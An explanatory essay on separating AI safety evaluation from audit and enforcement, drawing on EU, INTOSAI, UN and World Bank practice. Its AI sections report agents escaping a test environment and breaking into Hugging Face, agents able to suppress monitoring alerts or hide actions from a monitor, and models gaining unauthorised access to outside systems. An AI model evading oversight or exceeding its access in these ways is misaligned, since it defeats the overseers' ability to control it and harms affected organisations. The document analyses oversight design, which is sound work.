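# Separating Safety Evaluation from Audit and Enforcement for AI Developers

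## What is being separated, and why does it matter for AI?

Overseeing the companies that build advanced AI systems includes finding out what a system can do and how it fails (evaluation), checking whether its developer meets its obligations (audit), and possibly punishing breaches (enforcement). Separating evaluation from audit and enforcement means assigning evaluation to people who do not punish breaches, and sometimes also withholding their findings from those who do.

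Suppose an evaluator spends some weeks inside an AI company that uses AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) in its own research. The company has assured the public that a monitoring system watches these agents, but the evaluator finds that the system misses unauthorised activity. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this example to show what a developer may fear from letting outsiders in. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, when two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of the company's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot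 review*.

The evaluator's powers affect both what employees risk by helping her and who decides what to do about her findings. If she can fine the company, an engineer who explains the monitor to her is helping to build a case against his employer. If she cannot fine anyone but must report serious flaws to a regulator, she loses control of a finding once she writes it down, and the regulator decides how much it matters. If she can do neither, the company decides. METR and Redwood's only power over OpenAI was to publish, and they could publish little. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. The two groups could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

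The monitor has the same flaw whatever powers the evaluator holds, but those powers determine who acts on it. They may also affect how much the company would have let her see, and most of the disagreement is about how large that effect is.

### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and enforcement

AI evaluation means testing or investigating an AI system, or the safeguards around it, to learn about its capabilities, behaviour and risks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the finished model, a variant without the usual guardrails, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR then began running the model through a suite of software tasks. It aimed to produce a measurement, with warnings about how to interpret it, and OpenAI could not pass or fail. The work on OpenAI's monitor was also evaluation, because the monitor is a safeguard.

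The monitor is an example of monitoring, which is the continuous, routine collection of data on how an activity is going, normally by those who run it. A developer's system tracks what its agents do and flags actions that look harmful, and staff are supposed to review the flags. Outsiders could do some of this work too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to combine periodic deep assessments with automated checks on the parts of a system that change quickly, because a conclusion that was correct when reached can become misleading within days or weeks.

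An audit is an independent check of records, systems or conduct against stated criteria that ends in a formal conclusion. Charnock and colleagues describe Illinois' SB 315 as requiring large frontier developers (those with the most capable models) to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. Developers can also set the criteria themselves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared the models Anthropic had in mid-July with an early-warning threshold the company had set for itself. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR called this a review, but it reasoned as an auditor does, by independently judging the facts against a stated criterion.

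Enforcement is the use of legal power to order, restrict or penalise. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the escape of its agents from a test environment in July and their break-in at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from those he considers risky. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he is suing under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he alleges OpenAI had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October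 that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

Much writing on AI oversight does not distinguish evaluation from audit. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as both verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. In the voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, AI companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026), which suggests that either would do. Public finance, which has long had its own terms for these jobs, distinguishes them more carefully. The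 distinction matters in practice because an evaluator can measure a model's hacking ability without a set of rules, whereas an auditor can find a breach of the rules that an enforcer can act on.

### What a developer can show, and what it can leave unsaid

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but outside evaluators need the developer's permission to see much of what determines the risk inside the company.

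Unreleased models are the clearest case. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. External evaluators need the developer's consent to test earlier models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and let METR examine their most capable internal models.

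Even an evaluator with access to the model may miss a fault in the systems around it. Charnock and colleagues recount how METR, working inside Anthropic in March 2026, found that a change to one software setting made the company's system misclassify traffic from its own agents, so that monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face break-in separately from their study of OpenAI's monitor. They could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly, and they had to ask OpenAI for a fuller set of transcripts than the one it first gave them.

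A company's employees know where its weak spots are, but the company can decide which of them its evaluators meet. Apollo Research, which began a study of OpenAI's models in November, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others. Employees who bypass such procedures may be punished. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of passing sensitive information to an outside review group and others without following the proper procedures. The researchers maintain that they acted within their remit, as Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports.

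Incident records raise a different difficulty, because a company can hand over only what it has recorded. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing its cybersecurity tests had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Charnock and colleagues note that these incidents at first went undetected. An evaluator who asked for the incident file during that time would have found no mention of them, even if everyone at the company had been honest with her.

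Candour therefore requires more than honest answers, because a developer must also be willing to look for, record and share unfavourable facts that it could have left undiscovered or undisclosed. Outsiders find it harder to judge whether a developer has looked, since a redaction is usually visible but a failure to search old logs, for example, leaves no trace. A developer can also be more open with one audience than another, and Anthropic was much more candid with METR than with the public. It gave the evaluators access to extensive non-public data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions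 made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap.

### Tasks, organisations and information

"Separation" can refer to three different things, and arguments about AI oversight often slide from one to another.

Separation of tasks assigns testing, compliance checks and punishment to different people. They may all work for one agency under one head, as in a regulator with a laboratory and a separate legal department. Separation of organisations assigns the work to different bodies, each with its own leadership and budget. Separation of information depends on a rule, here called an information barrier, that stops enforcement staff from receiving the evaluators' material or limits how they may use it.

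An evaluator's findings can reach an enforcer even when the two are separate organisations. METR and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, have no common management, but Bonta can read and cite whatever METR publishes, and a court may be able to compel the disclosure of more. Charnock and colleagues mention the American bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to produce a security consultant's forensic report on a breach of its systems. The consultant worked for the bank and had no part in enforcement. For AI evaluators, Charnock and colleagues suggest contracts that would require the evaluator to warn the developer of such a demand, where the law allows, and to seek a protective order. These steps might narrow the disclosure but may not prevent it.

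Conversely, one agency could employ both evaluators and prosecutors but bar the prosecutors from reading the evaluators' files. It would look like a single powerful regulator from outside, but a developer might have less to fear from talking to its evaluators than from talking to a nonprofit whose notes a court can demand.

An information barrier can also allow exceptions through referral, in which an evaluator passes a finding to a body with enforcement power. A law or contract can make referral optional or compulsory, for every flaw or only for serious ones. The evaluator in the opening example who must report serious flaws to a regulator does a different job from the regulator and works for a different body, but no information barrier separates them for those flaws. A company that worries about punishment has reason to care more about who receives the findings than about which body the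 evaluator works for.

### Independence from the developer is another matter

Whether the evaluator is independent of the company she examines depends on who pays and appoints her and, in practice, also on who sets her terms, so none of these separations settles it.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) NPR found that Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators Anthropic took in, also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies. METR takes no direct payment from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.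 Developers can also limit the time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the model Astra before release but got four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

An evaluator can be separate from enforcement and still depend heavily on the developer. METR had no power to penalise anyone when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. A government inspector with the power to fine would not need the company's money or approval, but would combine evaluation with enforcement. Brundage and colleagues propose remedies for dependence on the developer, including compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a lenient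 auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and audit. A legislature could adopt all of these and would still have to decide whether evaluators should be able to penalise developers.

### Two opposed claims

One side holds that sanctions make developers hide problems. A company that expects to be penalized for what evaluators find will admit fewer evaluators and show them less, and it may also search less hard for problems itself. Charnock and colleagues see a milder form of this danger even when the evaluator cannot impose fines. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that admits evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid by refusing.

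The other side argues that companies ignore evaluators who have no power. A company can accept a report, redact it and carry on, or give evaluators so little time that they find little. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. A legal right to evaluate is weaker than a power to punish, but people who call for either have the same complaint.

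The choice became pressing in 2026 because evaluators and enforcers reached the same companies within months of each other. After the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders employee-like access to their internal systems, called embedded assessment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four organisations that would get this access, and California filed its lawsuit the same day.

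## How does public finance define evaluation, monitoring, audit and control?

A government that pays others to build roads or run training courses needs to know whether the work is going ahead, whether the bills are genuine, whether the accounts are reliable and whether the spending did any good. Officials in the European Union (EU) and in national audit offices call these checks monitoring, control, audit and evaluation, respectively. They have been refining the definitions since the 1990s, though some still overlap.

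### Monitoring, evaluation and audit in the EU

The European Commission's short introduction to evaluation, *Evaluation of EU Activities* (2005), describes a public programme as a chain of causes and effects. Inputs are the money and staff used, along with any costs that fall on others. Outputs are what the programme directly supplies, such as courses. Results are the first effects on the people it serves, and impacts are the later and wider effects, such as a change in a region's unemployment.

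Monitoring mainly covers the early part of this chain. The Commission defines it as the continuous and systematic collection of data, mostly numbers, on how a programme is going, and usually not on its effects. Managers use the data to adjust the programme while it runs, and evaluators use them later.

Evaluation can cover the whole chain, and it has to end in a judgement. The Commission defines it as the "judgement of interventions according to their results, impacts and needs they aim to satisfy". Because the definition includes needs, an evaluator can ask whether the programme tackled the right problem. The Commission lists ten issues for evaluators, including relevance (whether the objectives fit the problem), effectiveness (whether the programme achieved them), efficiency (whether it did so at a reasonable cost) and sustainability (whether the benefits are likely to last). Evaluators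 can ask these questions before a programme starts, while it runs or after it ends.

Some evaluations hold a programme to account for its results or help to decide its budget, while others help its managers run it better. Managers have more to lose by speaking frankly to the first kind of evaluator, even though neither kind can punish them.

The European Commission describes audit as ranging from financial audit, which concentrates on inputs and outputs, to performance audit, which may share features with evaluation. Auditors check whether information is reliable, people have followed the rules, assets are safe and managers have used resources economically and efficiently. They also check whether a programme has met its objectives, which is very close to what evaluators call effectiveness.

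Current EU guidance keeps these distinctions. *Evaluation basics*, EU CAP Network's guide to evaluating the EU's Common Agricultural Policy, repeats the 2005 definition of evaluation almost word for word but has only five criteria: relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency and "EU value added", meaning what the EU achieved beyond what its member states could have done alone. It also puts more weight on causation. Monitoring data might show that farms hired more people after receiving a grant. An evaluator has to work out how many of those jobs would not have been created without the grant.

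### Control before payment, audit after it

The Commission's comparison of evaluation, monitoring and audit leaves out control, but anyone who claims EU money has to go through it. Interreg, the EU scheme for joint projects across national borders, reimburses the costs of the organisations that take part. Interreg Baltic Sea Region's *Definition of the terms* defines control as the checks made before reimbursement. The programme's managers, and controllers chosen by each country, check that the spending is legal and regular. Each year, auditors examine a sample of the spending that the programme has already reimbursed and declared to the Commission. Controllers can therefore stop payment on a false invoice, which auditors cannot do because they see it only after reimbursement.

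The French word *contrôle* has a much wider meaning than the English "control". French minutes from the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI, 2019) refer to national audit offices as *institutions supérieures de contrôle*, although their main work is audit. The Portuguese word *controle* is similarly broad. Instituto Rui Barbosa's *Avaliação de Políticas Públicas* (2020), a Brazilian translation of INTOSAI guidance, describes the mission of audit offices as *controle externo*, or external control.

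This wider sense sometimes appears in English. The French Court of Accounts chaired the working group behind INTOSAI's *Guidelines on the Evaluation of Public Policies* (2016), which describe evaluation as different from "other forms of control and audit". "Control" there presumably means official oversight in general, since there would be little need to distinguish policy evaluation from checking invoices. AI researchers use "control" in yet another sense, for technical measures that stop an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to.

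### Where INTOSAI separates audit from evaluation

INTOSAI sets standards for national audit offices. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) defines audit as gathering and assessing evidence to find out whether information or actual conditions conform to criteria. The criteria may come from laws, standards or good practice, and the auditor should make them available to the report's users.

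Public auditors do three main kinds of work. In a financial audit, they test whether accounts are free from serious misstatement. In a compliance audit, they test whether an organisation has followed the rules that govern it, which can include laws, codes and agreed terms. In a performance audit, they ask whether a programme is running economically, efficiently and effectively, and whether it could do better.

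The three criteria for performance audit come from INTOSAI's *Performance Audit Principles* (ISSAI 300). Economy means keeping down the cost of resources while getting them on time and in the right quantity and quality. Efficiency means getting the most output from those resources. Effectiveness means meeting the objectives and achieving the intended results. A programme can do well on one criterion and badly on another. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's *Performance Audit ISSAI Implementation Handbook* (2026), a manual for audit offices, warns that an auditor who looks only at economy may encourage cheap programmes that do not work.

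INTOSAI explains how evaluation differs from this in separate guidelines on evaluating public policies. Its congress adopted them in December 2016, after audit offices and international organisations had sent in 149 comments, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Evaluation Working Group*. The guidelines were first labelled GOV 9400. In 2019 INTOSAI made editorial changes and reissued them as GUID 9020, *Evaluation of Public Policies* (2019). The final text, in Instituto Rui Barbosa's translation, separates the two activities in the same way as the July 2016 draft.

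Performance auditors mainly assess a policy's economy, efficiency and effectiveness up to its immediate outcomes, meaning its short-term effects on the people it is for. Evaluators also assess its long-term effects on those people and on society, including unintended effects. They consider its relevance, which is how well its objectives match the needs behind it, and its utility, which is whether it was worthwhile given all its effects and the needs it was supposed to meet. To answer these questions, evaluators may challenge objectives that a legislature has written into law, which performance auditors usually may not do. INTOSAI's *Central Concepts for Performance Auditing* (2019) explains that many audit offices have mandates that do not extend to reviewing the policy behind a programme.

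An evaluator may question a policy but has no power to change it. Under the INTOSAI guidelines, she must not prescribe what the policy should be, and her recommendations do not bind the government or the legislature. The guidelines also ask her to study a policy without concentrating on any one administrative unit, so she can conclude that the policy failed without finding that anyone did anything wrong. An audit, by contrast, always has what INTOSAI calls a responsible party, the person or organisation that answers for what the auditor examines.

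The same INTOSAI guidelines, however, describe evaluation as "a very large heading" that covers several categories of audit, including performance audit. The working group thought it would be useless to set a boundary on what counts as evaluation, because practice varies so much. Some audit offices find it hard to distinguish evaluation from audit, and evaluation is sometimes seen as only a part of performance audit.

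Time horizon is the least reliable way to distinguish evaluation from performance audit. INTOSAI's guidance for performance auditors counts long-term effects as outcomes, so an auditor who studies effectiveness may follow a policy well past its immediate results. The INTOSAI Development Initiative's 2026 manual describes how auditors might compare people a programme reached with people it did not, though it warns that suitable comparisons are often lacking. Objectives are a more reliable distinction, because the same manual tells performance auditors not to question the legislature's intentions and to examine whether flaws in implementation kept the policy from meeting its goals.

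### One retraining programme, four jobs

Evaluation, monitoring, audit and control can lead to different conclusions about the same spending. In an invented example, a region uses €10 million of EU money to retrain 2,000 coal miners who have lost their jobs. It aims to have half of them in work a year after their courses end. Private companies run the courses and claim back their costs from the region, which pays 500 claims of €20,000 each.

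The programme's own staff do the monitoring. They count trainees every month, and after three months they notice that 300 people have enrolled instead of the planned 500. Most of the shortfall is in one town, where the classes start before the first bus arrives, so they move the classes. They can fix this without knowing whether the training helps anyone find a job.

Control begins when the invoices come in. One company bills €20,000 for a welding course, and the controller asks for the attendance sheets. There are none because the course never ran, so she rejects the invoice and the region keeps the money.

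The following year an auditor picks 50 of the 500 paid claims at random and compares each with the contract and the attendance records. Two break the funding rules. If the sample is typical, about 4% of the spending, or €400,000, was irregular, although with only 50 claims the true figure could easily be much lower or higher. She does not need to check whether the trainees found work, but a performance auditor would. That auditor would find that 1,200 of the 2,000 miners (60%) had jobs a year after their courses, which beat the programme's target.

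The evaluator wants to know how many of those 1,200 would have found work without the programme. She finds a group of miners who did not take part but resemble the trainees in age, skills and local job prospects. After a year, 54% of this comparison group had jobs. If the two groups are comparable, the programme raised employment by six percentage points, or about 120 people. The region spent roughly €8,300 for every trainee who found work, but more than €83,000 for every trainee who found work because of the programme.

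Even that may overstate the programme's effect. Miners who sign up for a course may be keener to work than those who do not, and some trainees may have taken jobs that their neighbours would otherwise have got. But the benefits may take longer than a year to appear, so the evaluator would want to check again later. She might also ask whether the miners needed retraining at all, or whether the region needed more employers. That is a question about relevance, which the performance auditor would probably have to leave out.

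The controller and the auditor have each found claims that broke the rules, and they know which companies made them. The evaluator has found that the programme did little good, which is not a breach, because it could happen even if everyone followed the rules. The programme's managers still have a reason to be wary of her, because her report could lose them their budget. People can therefore have reasons to hide things from an evaluator even when she has no power to punish them.

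### Which parts carry over to AI

Monitoring is the easiest of the four to apply to AI developers, since a developer tracks its agents much as the region counts its trainees. But the miners are unlikely to tamper with the count, whereas OpenAI says its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Outsiders therefore have more reason to test a developer's monitoring than to recount the trainees, because the monitoring has to work even when the agents might evade it.

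Control has no obvious counterpart in AI development, because governments do not reimburse developers for making models. The closest equivalent is a check that a model must pass before its developer releases it or gives it more freedom inside the company. An EU controller checks on behalf of the programme that pays, and can refuse payment. A developer that checks its own model, however, also decides whether to release it and has a commercial interest in the result. A test must have a pass mark to work as a form of control. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol had none, so it could not have served as this kind of check even if METR had finished it before release.

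Compliance audit fits AI fairly well. The yearly audits that Illinois requires check a developer's conduct against its obligations, as a public auditor checks a claim against the funding rules. Since INTOSAI accepts codes and agreed terms as criteria, an auditor could also audit a developer against its own published safety policy. She would first have to decide whether the policy was relevant, understandable, complete, reliable and objective, as INTOSAI expects criteria to be. A company that writes its own criteria can make them vague or easy to meet.

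Random sampling is harder to apply to AI companies. The region's auditor could choose claims at random because she had a list of every payment. An AI auditor could sample records of what a company's agents did, but she would learn little from the sample unless the company gave her the complete set of records. METR and Redwood did not at first get the complete set from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in.

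### AI evaluation measures more often than it judges

The comparison with public finance fails most clearly for evaluation. Programme evaluation, which INTOSAI now calls public policy evaluation, judges whether a policy did any good. AI evaluation often only measures a system, for example how long a software task it can complete or whether it can break into a network. Even an alarming result does not show whether the developer's safety policy is working or whether it deals with the right dangers.

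A closer counterpart to the miners' evaluation would be a study of whether a developer's precautions, or a government's AI law, had reduced harm compared with what would have happened otherwise. INTOSAI's approach does not limit such studies to public spending. Its working group moved from "programme" to "policy" partly to include regulation and "soft law", meaning rules that nobody can enforce in court. An evaluator could study the voluntary White House accord this way, but would struggle to find a comparison group of similar companies that had not signed.

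Tests of safeguards fall somewhere between measuring a system and judging a policy. When METR and Redwood studied OpenAI's monitor, they tested whether a precaution did what the company intended, which is close to what ISSAI 300 calls effectiveness. If the developer allows it, an AI evaluator can run the same model on the same task with and without a safeguard. That gives her an advantage over an evaluator in public finance, who can't observe the same miner over the same year both with and without the course.

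### What AI authors mean by "audit"

Some writers on AI who treat evaluation as part of audit also include monitoring. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) uses "audit" to cover exploratory evaluations, targeted auditing and monitoring. This usage, like that of Brundage and colleagues, reverses the one in INTOSAI's guidelines, which treat audit as part of evaluation.

The broad usage has some basis in public auditing. INTOSAI distinguishes attestation engagements, in which the organisation measures itself and the auditor checks the result, from direct reporting engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. Verifying a developer's published test scores resembles the first, and running one's own tests resembles the second. Both still require criteria before anyone can conclude that a model has failed to conform.

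The choice of word could have practical effects once a legislature attaches duties to it. Suppose a law requires auditors to send their findings to a regulator. If the law defines "audit" as broadly as Stein and colleagues do, the regulator might receive exploratory test results and routine monitoring data as well as findings that a developer broke a rule. Under a narrower definition, an evaluator could withhold exploratory results from the regulator until someone compared them with a rule. A developer would want to know which definition applied before deciding how much to show the evaluator.

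A narrow definition would not completely separate the two jobs, because measurement and compliance are more closely linked in AI than in the retraining programme. The miners' employment rate does not show whether an invoice was false, so the region can give the evaluation to people who never look at a claim. But an AI developer's obligations may depend on its models' abilities, as with the early-warning threshold that Anthropic set for itself. Anyone who measures such an ability, even out of scientific curiosity, may produce the main evidence that a developer has passed a threshold and taken on new duties.

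## Does public finance give these jobs to separate bodies?

Public finance has no standard arrangement. In the EU's regional funds, auditors are kept separate from the officials who spend the money, but those officials may organise their own evaluations. France's national audit office audits, evaluates and judges. United Nations agencies differ on whether to put evaluators in the same office as auditors, and the World Bank has a separate unit for each job.

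### Who checks EU regional money

Countries run the EU's regional programmes and claim the money back from the European Commission. Article 71 of Regulation 2021/1060 (European Union, 2023, consolidated text) requires each country to name a managing authority and an audit authority for every programme.

In the miners' example, the region would be the managing authority. It chooses projects, checks and pays claims, and under Article 74 must "prevent, detect and correct irregularities". An official who has approved a project may be reluctant to find fault with it later, so Article 71 requires "separation of functions between and within the programme authorities".

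The audit authority must be a public body and "functionally independent from the auditees". A functionally independent unit is free to reach its own conclusions even if it belongs to the same organisation as the people it examines. The authority can hire private auditors if they are also functionally independent. It audits the programme's systems, its accounts and a sample of its projects, and gives the Commission an opinion every year.

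Evaluators can be much closer to the managers. Article 44 makes the country or the managing authority responsible for evaluations and lets them use "internal or external experts who are functionally independent". The region could ask its own staff to judge the retraining programme, as long as nobody dictated their conclusions. It could also write the evaluation plan, which a committee of officials and outside partners would have to approve. These evaluations are meant to improve how programmes are designed and run, which may be why the rules let evaluators work so close to the people who could use their advice.

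Most of this separation is at the national level. The Commission itself evaluates each fund, audits the countries' systems and can take money back. Information is also mostly shared. Article 44 requires every evaluation to be published, so any auditor can read it. The managing authority also has to store the data that evaluators, controllers and auditors need, and Article 80 requires auditors to use those records before they ask the recipients of the money for more information.

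### Which findings cost money

The EU calls the cancellation of support a financial correction. Under Article 103, a country must cancel support for spending that turns out to be irregular. Article 104 lets the Commission cut a programme's support in three cases: a serious deficiency in the programme's checks has put money already paid at risk, accounts the Commission has already accepted contain irregular spending that the country did not detect and report, or the country has failed to meet its obligations under the rules on suspended payments.

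An evaluator's conclusion that a programme did little good is not among these grounds. In the miners' example, the evaluator's finding would not by itself lead to a correction, even though it raised doubts about the whole €10 million. The auditor's estimate of 4% irregular spending would matter more, because Article 98 makes accounts inadmissible if more than 2% of the spending in them is still irregular after corrections. The region would have to take out about €200,000, including the two bad claims, before the Commission could accept its accounts.

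The Just Transition Fund, which helps regions that depend on fossil fuels, is one exception, because Article 104 allows the fund's own rules to add corrections for missed targets. A programme for former coal miners might draw on this fund, but the region would probably still keep its money, because the programme beat its employment target.

The EU can also pay for results instead of reimbursing costs. Auditors then check whether the programme achieved the results, so a programme can lose funding even if none of its invoices are false.

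The regulation also rewards countries for finding their own mistakes. A country that cancels support for an irregular project can spend the money elsewhere in the same programme. If the Commission finds the irregularity later, in accounts it has already accepted, the country cannot reuse the money. In the region's case, cancelling the two bad claims would free €40,000 for other courses, which would be lost if the Commission found them later. The possible loss gives officials a reason to look for errors, but only if they think the Commission might otherwise find them.

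*Governance of cohesion funds*, by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, cites reports by the European Court of Auditors that the European Commission approves payments too leniently. It adds that the Commission's audit directorate for these funds has no power to impose changes on national audit authorities.

### Courts that audit and evaluate

The European Court of Auditors checks the Commission from outside. Despite its name, it does not try cases, and it cannot impose fines or order repayment. It audits accounts and compliance, and publishes special reports on the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of EU spending. Stephenson (2017), in *Reconciling Audit and Evaluation*, describes how these reports grew in importance over two decades and asks whether they resemble evaluation studies. He says their value judgements about what the EU budget achieved arguably make the court's work more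 political.

France's Cour des comptes can also punish. The 2025 article *Performance Audit and Public Policy Evaluation* lists four missions for the court. The court judges public accounts, which can lead to financial sanctions. It examines whether public bodies spend money properly and effectively, and it certifies the accounts of the state and the social security system. Since a constitutional change in 2008, it has also had a formal duty to evaluate public policies, including their relevance and impact.

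A French official who explains to the court's evaluators why a policy failed is therefore talking to an institution that can penalise public managers. The explanation might reveal an offence, such as signing a contract without authority. The court separates evaluation from punishment internally. Since a reform took effect in 2023, one chamber has tried cases of serious financial misconduct, and a public prosecutor decides which cases it hears. The other chambers can refer cases to the prosecutor but cannot start a trial. The official's risk depends partly on what the evaluators choose to refer.

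The court also sends provisional findings to the bodies it has examined and considers their replies before it settles its conclusions. The French call this a *procédure contradictoire*, and EU law has borrowed the term as "contradictory procedure".

The European Union's regulation gives more detailed steps for the Commission's on-the-spot audits. The Commission normally gives 15 working days' notice and must send its preliminary findings within three months of the audit's last day. The country replies, and the Commission has three months from receiving a complete reply to send its report. If the Commission then proposes a financial correction, the country has two months to show that the irregularity is smaller than the Commission thinks, and it gets a hearing if it still disagrees.

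These rights protect the audited body from factual mistakes and give it time to prepare a defence, but do not let it edit the report. OpenAI had more control over what the public learned from METR and Redwood, because it could redact their summary. An AI company could have the right to answer an evaluator's findings but not to remove them.

### Evaluators inside UN oversight offices

At the United Nations Secretariat, evaluators, auditors and investigators all work in the Office of Internal Oversight Services, so staff who speak to an evaluator are speaking to a colleague of the people who investigate misconduct. The United Nations Evaluation Group, a network of the UN's evaluation offices, reports in *United Nations Office of Internal Oversight Services* that the office had 325 staff and a budget of about $61 million in 2013.

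Other UN bodies have made different choices. Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas (2014) studied 28 of them for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's own inspectorate, in *Analysis of the evaluation function in the United Nations system*. Twenty-four had a central evaluation function. The report gives two slightly different counts of where these bodies placed it. In one, 11 of the 24 had a separate evaluation office, nine placed the function in an internal oversight office, and four placed it with senior management.

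The inspectors scored each function's maturity from 1 to 10, using 66 indicators covering areas such as independence, resources, quality and use. Stand-alone functions scored higher on average. When the agencies' individual scores are averaged by agency size, stand-alone functions score higher than those in oversight offices in every size group. Size might otherwise explain the difference, because small agencies tended to score lower and were more likely to combine offices.

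| Agency's annual budget | Stand-alone | In an oversight office | With senior management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $300 million | 5.6 (4 agencies) | 3.7 (3) | 4.7 (2) |
| $300 million to $1 billion | 6.2 (3) | 5.2 (4) | 5.3 (1) |
| Over $1 billion | 6.5 (4) | 5.5 (2) | 3.8 (1) |
| All | 6.1 (11) | 4.7 (9) | 4.6 (4) |

With so few agencies in each group, one or two unusual scores could change the result. The measure may also be biased towards stand-alone offices. The inspectors based their indicators partly on UNEG's norms and standards, and some large agencies had created stand-alone offices partly in response to those norms. An agency that followed the norms closely would be more likely both to have a stand-alone office and to score well.

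Prom-Jackson and Bartsiotas suggest several reasons why evaluation suffers in a shared office. It can lose its identity among the other oversight work, and its findings often appear only in a general oversight report, so the agency's governing body may never discuss them separately. Quality reviews of its reports also tend to be weak. None of these reasons involves staff being afraid to talk to evaluators.

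The inspectors also did not conclude that every agency should split its office. The Office of Internal Oversight Services scored 6.2, and UNESCO, which also had a distinct evaluation unit inside its oversight office, scored 6.1. But UNRWA, the agency for Palestinian refugees, had the same structure and scored only 3.4, the lowest of the 24. The inspectors attributed the better results partly to adequate staff and money. They told agencies with combined offices to strengthen evaluation within those offices. They also recommended that heads of evaluation serve a single term of five to seven years and never return to the agency.

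Some small agencies had put evaluators with auditors so that evaluators could share the auditors' independence from management. UNEG's norms, revised in 2016, also call for evaluation to be independent of management, and an oversight office can meet that requirement. But this arrangement may also bring evaluators closer to investigators, whom the staff they interview may fear more. The same could happen if a government moved AI evaluation from companies to a regulator.

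In August 2014, by contrast, the World Health Organization moved evaluation out of its internal oversight office and into a new unit for evaluation and organisational learning.

### The World Bank's separate units

The World Bank, which lends to governments for development, divides the work among several units. Its Independent Evaluation Group judges whether projects and policies achieved their aims, and reports to the board that represents the member countries rather than to the Bank's management. An internal audit unit examines the Bank's controls and risk management. The Integrity Vice Presidency investigates fraud and corruption in projects the Bank finances.

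The Bank separates investigation from punishment as well as from evaluation. Its investigators present their evidence to a suspension and debarment officer, who can recommend barring a company from Bank-financed contracts. A company that contests the case can take it to the Bank's Sanctions Board.

However, all these units belong to one institution, so an evaluator who notices a forged invoice can easily tell an investigator about it unless a rule forbids this.

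### Watchdogs and sheepdogs

Scholars have argued since at least the 1980s about whether auditors can also be evaluators. Much of the early debate concerned the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the first national audit office with an official duty to evaluate programmes. Congress gave it that duty in the 1970s, as *Performance Audit and Public Policy Evaluation* recounts. Eleanor Chelimsky, who led programme evaluation there, compared the two professions in articles published in 1985 and 1996. The 2025 article cites her to support its view that audit and evaluation are complementary.

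In the title of a 1996 paper, Christopher Pollitt and Hilkka Summa ask whether performance audit and evaluation are similar tools with different relationships. An auditor and an evaluator might use the same interviews and statistics but answer to different people, and their findings might have different consequences. If so, teaching auditors evaluation methods would not by itself change how officials treat them.

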